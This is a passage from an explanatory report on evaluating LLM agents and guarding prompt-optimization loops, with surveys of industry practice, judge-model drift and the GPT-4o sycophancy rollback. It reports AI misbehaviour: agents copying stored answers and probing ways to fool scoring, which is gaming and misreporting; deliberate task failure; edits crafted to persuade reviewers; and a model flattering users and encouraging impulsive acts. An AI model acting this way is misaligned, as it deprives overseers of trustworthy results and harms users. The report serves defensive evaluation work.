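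Reading the old and new prompts side by side would have helped Wahi too, because the empty rubric, the missing tax rules and the stock passage were all visible in the text.

### What each safeguard can catch

Wahi now uses five safeguards. The last column is an assessment of what each one leaves uncovered.

| Safeguard | What it does | Failure it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Keeps stored answers and unnecessary tools away from the agent | Copied answers | A mistaken judge or label |
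| Separate roles | Prevents any component from both drafting and applying an edit | An edit approved only by its author | An edit written to persuade the reviewer |
| Mechanical checks | Limit the size of edits, ban new instructions to use tools and protect the output format | A deleted rubric or an unreadable format | A harmful edit in the correct format |
| Held-out tasks | Hide some tasks from the components that diagnose, draft and review | Rules that fit only the training tasks | A flaw shared by all the tasks |
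| Unpassable task | Raises an alarm when an agent gives an answer that honest work can't produce | Access to answers by any route | An agent that fails the task on purpose |

The mechanical checks override the reviewer, but not the judge that grades the tasks. Step 5 keeps or reverts an edit based on the pass rate, which a judge determines in the two free-form contract suites. A judge also grades the explanations in the compliance suites. The stock passage could therefore pass every safeguard. It is a small edit that uses no tools, leaves the format unchanged and would probably raise scores on held-out tasks too.

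The reviewer handles questions that a mechanical check can't settle, such as whether a rule reflects the subject matter or only the test tasks. In the shop, "refuse refunds after 30 days" is a good rule if it comes from the refund policy, but it may be wrong for the next customer if the loop inferred it from three failed tasks. The reviewer also makes mistakes, and the drafter keeps the reviewer's objections from one attempt to the next, so an edit approved on the third attempt may be more persuasive without being better.

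Checks that use few tokens should run first. In one round on the 100-task suite, diagnosis, drafting and review used about 15,000 tokens, while running and grading the tasks used about 45 million.

### A task that no honest agent can pass

The fifth safeguard began by accident, when one contract task required the agent to report an ordinary period as a serious violation. No sensible reading of the contract leads to that answer, yet the agents with stored answers gave it. Wahi now plants such tasks on purpose and treats a perfect score as a reason to investigate. *Truthgate* (2026) similarly uses coding tasks whose tests no correct solution can pass, so it counts every pass as cheating.

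The shop could record an expected refund of 41.37 dollars for the 38-dollar kettle. An agent that refunds exactly 41.37 dollars has almost certainly seen the answer. Code should grade this task, because a lenient judge might pass an honest agent and cause a false alarm. The alarm should depend on this task alone, since an agent with access to only half the answers may not score 100%.

An impossible task should stay out of the training set and the reported pass rate. Otherwise, the critic will try to explain the failure and the drafter may add a harmful rule, as GEPA did after its impossible tasks. An impossible task should also let the agent finish with an ordinary, honest answer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in a 2026 OpenAI evaluation, the agents that began looking for ways to learn about and fool the scoring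 had usually received impossible tasks by mistake.

### How strong is the evidence for the safeguards?

Wahi logged 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 rounds:

| Reason | Count | What it shows about the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 | Any loop that reruns its tasks could catch these |
| The edit told the agent to use files or commands | 3 | The mechanical checks stopped these before a test run |
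| The edit added too many examples | 2 | The drafter's own instructions allowed three examples, but the check allowed one |
| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 | Wahi writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught this |
| An agent passed the unpassable task | 1 | This appears to be the incident that inspired the safeguard |

The three edits about files and commands are therefore the clearest successes for the new checks. The reviewer's approval isn't enough, because the reviewer had accepted all six edits that were later reversed. One of them lowered a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

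Wahi's best evidence that the improvements carry over to new tasks comes from the 100-task suite, which was split into 81 training tasks and 19 held-out tasks. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training tasks and 10.5 points on the held-out ones. Wahi thinks gains this similar are unlikely to be a coincidence.

But 10.5 points is only two of the 19 tasks, and rerunning an unchanged suite could move the result by one task. Even if no held-out task got worse, the exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.50. None of the safeguards rejected anything during this run, so we also can't tell from it whether they help.

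The study has other limits, most of which Wahi acknowledges. One author ran private systems built on a single model family, measured each pass rate once and had fewer than 20 tasks in most suites. The study did not compare the loop with the same loop without the safeguards. Wahi also says three of the 11 failures have no mechanical remedy, including the judge's confusion about severity and its rejection of correct explanations that were worded unexpectedly.

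In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) compare results with and without mechanical checks, though their checks examined the agent's outputs, not the text of each edit. They ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad on three benchmarks. The prompts for the two question-answering benchmarks included requirements that didn't affect the score, such as citing sources and keeping answers short.

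One check rejected any new prompt that led to more violations than the original. On HotpotQA, it rejected every optimized prompt, so accuracy stayed at 18.7%, compared with 40.6% to 53.6% for the three optimizers without the check.

Most of the violations occurred because the new prompts made the model reason before answering, and many responses reached the 200-token limit before the answer appeared. The scoring program counted each missing answer as a violation of every content requirement. When Han and Kim raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, these extra violations almost disappeared and accuracy rose further.

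The check was also too strict because it didn't allow for chance. In three HotpotQA runs, even the original prompt failed it by one or two tasks when retested. A second check gave zero to any output that broke a requirement. It reduced violations for GEPA and TextGrad but lowered their HotpotQA accuracy by 6 and 14 points, respectively.

A mechanical check can therefore be as wrong as a judge, and its mistakes can block every improvement. Before using a check to make final decisions, the shop should run it several times on the unchanged agent and on a few edits that people already know to be good or bad.

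## Surveys and practice: when measurement becomes a product process

Checking that evaluations are reliable takes time, and teams have to fit it into ordinary product development. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that model judges are common but few teams run anything like the automated loops described above.

### What teams report doing

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents. They based their main results on the 86 respondents whose systems were in production or in a pilot. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* reports a public survey with 1,340 responses. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who work on products built on language models, though many of these products were not agents.

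| Study | Period | Use judges | Use human graders | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | July to October 2025 | 52% | 74% | Recruited through Berkeley events, an online course and professional networks |
| LangChain | November to December 2025 | 53% | 60% | 63% from technology companies; LangChain sells evaluation tools |
| van der Maden and colleagues | February to May 2025 | 3 of 19 | 15 of 19 (experts) | Recruited through professional networks, social media and industry conferences |

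The first two rows need careful reading, even though they look consistent. Only 31 people answered Pan and colleagues' question about evaluation methods, so the 52% has a margin of error of about 18 points. Pan and colleagues write in their summary that 74% of agents depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so the figure shows only that people took part in the evaluation. LangChain seems to calculate its percentages only among organizations that run evaluations. If so, about 38% of all its respondents use judges, because 29.5% run no evaluations.

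A 2026 survey by Notion, the investment firm Amplify Partners and the hosting company Vercel drew 1,053 responses, with founders and AI engineers the largest groups. Respondents named evaluation more often than any other problem in their software stack, though only 20% chose it. Yaron (2026) reported in *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* that the most common evaluation method was still an informal "vibe" review, in which someone tries the product and forms an impression. The respondents are mostly enthusiastic builders, so the wider industry may be even less systematic.

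Prompt optimizers were rare in 2025. Of the 53 people who told Pan and colleagues how they write prompts, 9% used an optimizer, and only one of the 20 teams interviewed had explored using one.

### From occasional scores to a process

Teams often can't act on scores alone. Van der Maden and colleagues describe a "results-actionability gap", in which teams collect evaluation data but can't tell whether the prompt, the document search or the model caused a failure. One person they interviewed admitted that evaluations had not influenced the design at all. Another had linked every test to a written requirement, so a failed test immediately showed which requirement the product had broken.

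Anthropic's guide, published in January 2026, describes how to build such a link from the start. It recommends beginning with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, which a team can find in its bug tracker and support queue. That is enough at first because early changes tend to have large effects. If a change fixes ten of 50 tasks and breaks one, the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of about 0.01. A change to a mature agent might fix four tasks and break two, which gives a p-value of 0.69, so a larger suite is needed to detect such small effects.

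A good task is one where two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Anthropic also advises writing a reference solution that passes every grader, to prove that the task is possible. If a strong model fails a task in all of many trials, the task is probably broken.

The tasks should include cases where the agent should act and cases where it should not. When Anthropic built tests for web search in its Claude.ai assistant, it included questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions the model can answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Testing only the first kind would have rewarded a model that searches for everything. It still took many rounds of changes to strike a balance between searching too often and too rarely.

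The suite also needs an owner. Anthropic tried several arrangements and concluded that a dedicated team should maintain the shared software, while product teams and subject experts write most of the tasks and run the evaluations. It encourages salespeople and customer success managers to contribute tasks too, because they know what users expect. In a small company, the owner may be one person with the authority to stop a release.

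New tasks should start with a low pass rate, so that there is room to improve. Once the agent solves them reliably, they move into the regression suite, where the pass rate should stay near 100%. Descript, which makes a video editing agent, runs one suite for quality and another for regressions. Its criteria are "don't break things", "do what I asked", and "do it well". The company switched from manual grading to model judges, and people still check the judges' verdicts periodically.

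Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed have people check the judge as part of daily operation. Their judges attach a confidence score to each response, and experts review the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The random sample is essential because a judge can be wrong even when its confidence score is high, and reviewing only low-confidence responses would miss those mistakes.

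People should also check the tasks and the scoring code. In the CORE-Bench case described earlier, Anthropic doesn't report how much of the rise from 42% to 95% came from repairs to the tasks and grading and how much came from the less restrictive setup. Anthropic also describes tasks from the evaluator METR that told agents to reach a stated score but passed only agents that exceeded it. As a result, models that ignored the instruction did better than models that followed it.

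Monitoring after release is less common than testing before it. In LangChain's survey, 52% of organizations tested agents on fixed sets of tasks, while 37% evaluated them on live use, or 45% of those with agents in production. Live results can also arrive late. Pan and colleagues interviewed one team whose agent handles insurance approvals. The team learns about mistakes only when they cause financial losses or delay a patient's approval.

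### Criteria that change during grading

A team can't write a complete rubric in advance. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar (2024) named this problem "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria partly by grading, and some criteria depend on which outputs they see. The study came from work on EvalGen, a tool that proposes several graders, asks a person to grade some outputs, and keeps the graders that agree best with that person.

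Suppose the shop's support manager starts grading with the criterion "The agent acknowledged the inconvenience". After 30 transcripts, the manager notices that three apologies in one conversation sound insincere and starts failing runs for excessive apology. The first 30 verdicts now follow a different standard from the rest. A judge measured against these mixed labels would appear to make errors that were caused by the manager's change of mind, so the manager should rewrite the criterion and grade the first 30 again.

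Hamel Husain, the consultant behind hamel.dev, recommends a method that makes such changes visible. One expert the team trusts passes or fails each run and writes a critique explaining why, in enough detail for a new employee to understand. The team puts some of these critiques into the judge's prompt as examples, compares the judge with the expert on other runs, and revises the prompt where they differ. In the kettle refund, the original criterion didn't specify whether asking for a refund counts as agreeing to an amount, so a useful critique might read: "Fail. The customer asked for a refund in step 1, but the agent never named a sum before paying. Asking for a refund is not agreeing to an amount."

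Relying on one expert keeps the labels consistent but hides reasonable disagreement, such as that among the physicians in HealthBench. A second person should therefore grade a sample.

One of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees, who works on an educational product, developed a similar method on their own. They examined their likes and dislikes, turned them into a list of quality markers and gave the list to a model as criteria. The model's examples of strong and weak passages were more useful than its numerical scores, and the interviewee still made the final decision.

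### When the judge model is replaced

Providers retire models, so a team will eventually have to change its judge. The new judge may be stricter or more lenient, or its scores may differ in ways that an average doesn't show. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compares the scores that older and newer versions of three open-weight models gave to the same machine learning research proposals.

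| Judge replacement | Change in average score | Proposals replaced in the top 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Higher, by 0.33 standard deviations | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Slightly lower, could be chance | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | Higher, by 0.45 standard deviations | 59% |

Some of this turnover would occur if the same judge scored the proposals twice, because the models ran with some randomness, but the Mistral result is too large for that explanation. The new version gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific rationale for each one, so a developer who read only the rationales would not have noticed. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones, so it could still detect the problems, but its scores no longer reflected them.

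Each kind of change needs a different response. If all scores move by a similar amount, a team can adjust for the shift. If the order of the items changes, the team must rescore the old items, because no conversion formula can restore the order. If nearly all the scores become identical, the team shouldn't use the new judge with that prompt. Zhang and Yang propose checking which change has occurred with about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples before the new judge scores anything important. They set the thresholds for this audit after seeing some of their data, but the audit then gave the expected diagnosis on two further pairs of models.

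Teams can't predict whether an update will raise or lower a judge's agreement with human scores, even within one company's models. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared judges' essay scores with human ones across five version updates. Agreement rose slightly from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by more from 4.5 to 4.6. The judges ran on a hosted service where the same model name can later point to different software, so a judge may change without the team deciding to change it.

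*Who Drifted* (2026) examines whether a change in scores comes from the agent or the judge. In one test, the judge keeps the same model but gets stricter instructions, which changes the scores as a new model might. The shop can check for changes in the judge by saving 100 old transcripts with human labels and having the judge grade them every week. The transcripts never change, so a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge or the scoring software.

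When the shop replaces its judge, it should grade the old agent's saved runs with the new judge before comparing agent versions. Suppose the old agent scored 70% with the old judge and the new agent scores 75% with the new one. If the new judge gives the old agent's runs 76%, the new agent scored 1 point lower than the old one under the same judge, not 5 points higher.

### The GPT-4o rollback

A team can have tests, live experiments and expert reviewers and still release a bad change if it hasn't decided how to weigh them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a case. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy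 in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward used in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

Before release, the model generally did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems. The company released the model based on the favorable results, despite the testers' impressions.

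The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal that training had just begun to reward. A model that learns to please users will get good ratings from them, so the test couldn't show whether the approval came at the users' expense. The shop would have the same problem if it trained its agent on satisfaction ratings and then used those ratings to approve the result.

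Monitoring after release worked much better. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the behavior was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or personality, even when the evidence is only indirect or qualitative and the A/B results look good. This gives testers' doubts a formal role, but doesn't specify how strong a doubt must be to block a release. A team can make such a rule more precise by requiring someone to investigate each concern and record the result before release.

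### Faster development and false confidence

Anthropic argues that evaluations speed up development, and writes that teams with evaluations can upgrade to a new model in days while others face weeks of testing. This is plausible, and DoorDash's switch to a faster model is one example. But Anthropic sells models, so it benefits from quick upgrades, and it offers no comparison of similar teams with and without evaluations.

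A test suite takes work to build and has to be maintained as the product changes. Bolt, whose agent builds apps, started on its evaluation system when the product was already widely used, and took three months to create it. Anthropic also warns that automated tests can create false confidence when they don't match real use, as happened with Shopify's workflow agent. Poorly matched tests can also hide progress. The code review company Qodo was initially unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because the company's tests used single short requests, while the model's gains were on longer tasks.

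False confidence in internal tests seems common. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August 2026 VentureBeat survey of 140 readers and panel members. Among those whose organizations test before release, 61% had seen an AI feature pass the tests and then cause a failure for customers within the past year. That figure is the share of respondents who saw at least one such failure rather than a failure rate, so one failure counts the same as 50, and a company with many features has more chances to have one. The survey also doesn't compare these companies with ones that don't test.

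In the same survey, 32% of respondents at organizations with autonomous agents already let automated results alone approve some production changes, and another 24% were working toward it. The combined share was 56%, down from 75% a month earlier, in July. The drop may partly reflect different respondents. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools also rose from 31% to 59% over that month, which is hard to explain by real adoption.

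How much evaluation is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Informal trials can be enough for a prototype that three colleagues use, but an agent that pays out money needs tests for wrong payments from its first day.

### A release decision for the refund agent

Suppose the shop's developers have added the instruction to state the amount and wait for a yes. The head of customer support owns the evaluation and writes the release conditions before anyone sees the results. All the figures are invented.

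| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| On 100 unused tasks where a refund is due, people find prior agreement more often, by more than the margin of error | 84 runs before, 95 after: a gain of 11 points, with a margin of about 7 |
| On 40 unused tasks where the agent should refuse, the database shows no refund | No refunds |
| No task in the regression suite fails two or more of five reruns | Two of 50 tasks failed at first, then passed all five reruns |
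| Completed refunds fall by no more than 3 points, even allowing for the margin of error | 94 before, 91 after: a loss of 3 points, with a margin of about 5 |
| Two support workers try the agent, and a developer investigates any concern | One worker noticed that it sometimes asks for agreement twice |

The human grading covers 200 runs and takes just under seven hours. The judge passes 86 of the old runs and 98 of the new ones, a gain close to the human figure. But it passes four of the new version's five bad runs, compared with four of the old version's 16. In three of the new version's four, the agent named the amount and paid before the customer could answer. The developers therefore replace the judge on this criterion with code that requires a customer message between the amount and the payment. The code can't determine whether the customer agreed, so people will keep reading a sample.

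The result for the second condition, no wrong refunds in 40 tasks, is reassuring, but the true rate could still be as high as 7%. The shop therefore keeps its rule that a person approves any refund above 100 dollars.

A developer investigates the support worker's concern and finds repeated requests for agreement in six of the 100 runs. In two of those six, the customer left before receiving the refund. The owner decides that the problem doesn't block the release and adds it to the list for the next round. Changing the prompt now would create a new version, and the 100 tasks could no longer serve as an unused test set.

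The fourth condition remains unresolved, because the true loss of completed refunds could be as large as 8 points. The owner had planned to put the new version through a limited live test if only this condition was unclear. The shop randomly assigns 2,000 damage claims to each version. The old version completes refunds in 90.4% of its claims and the new one in 89.5%, a loss of 0.9 points with a margin of error of 1.9. The loss is therefore unlikely to exceed 2.8 points, which is within the limit of 3.

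The owner releases the new version to all customers and keeps the old one ready. The owner also adds the consent tasks to the regression suite, along with new tasks made from the three runs in which the agent paid too early. If a weekly sample of 200 refunds contains more than 20 without prior agreement, the owner's rule is that the shop restores the old version that day and investigates afterward.
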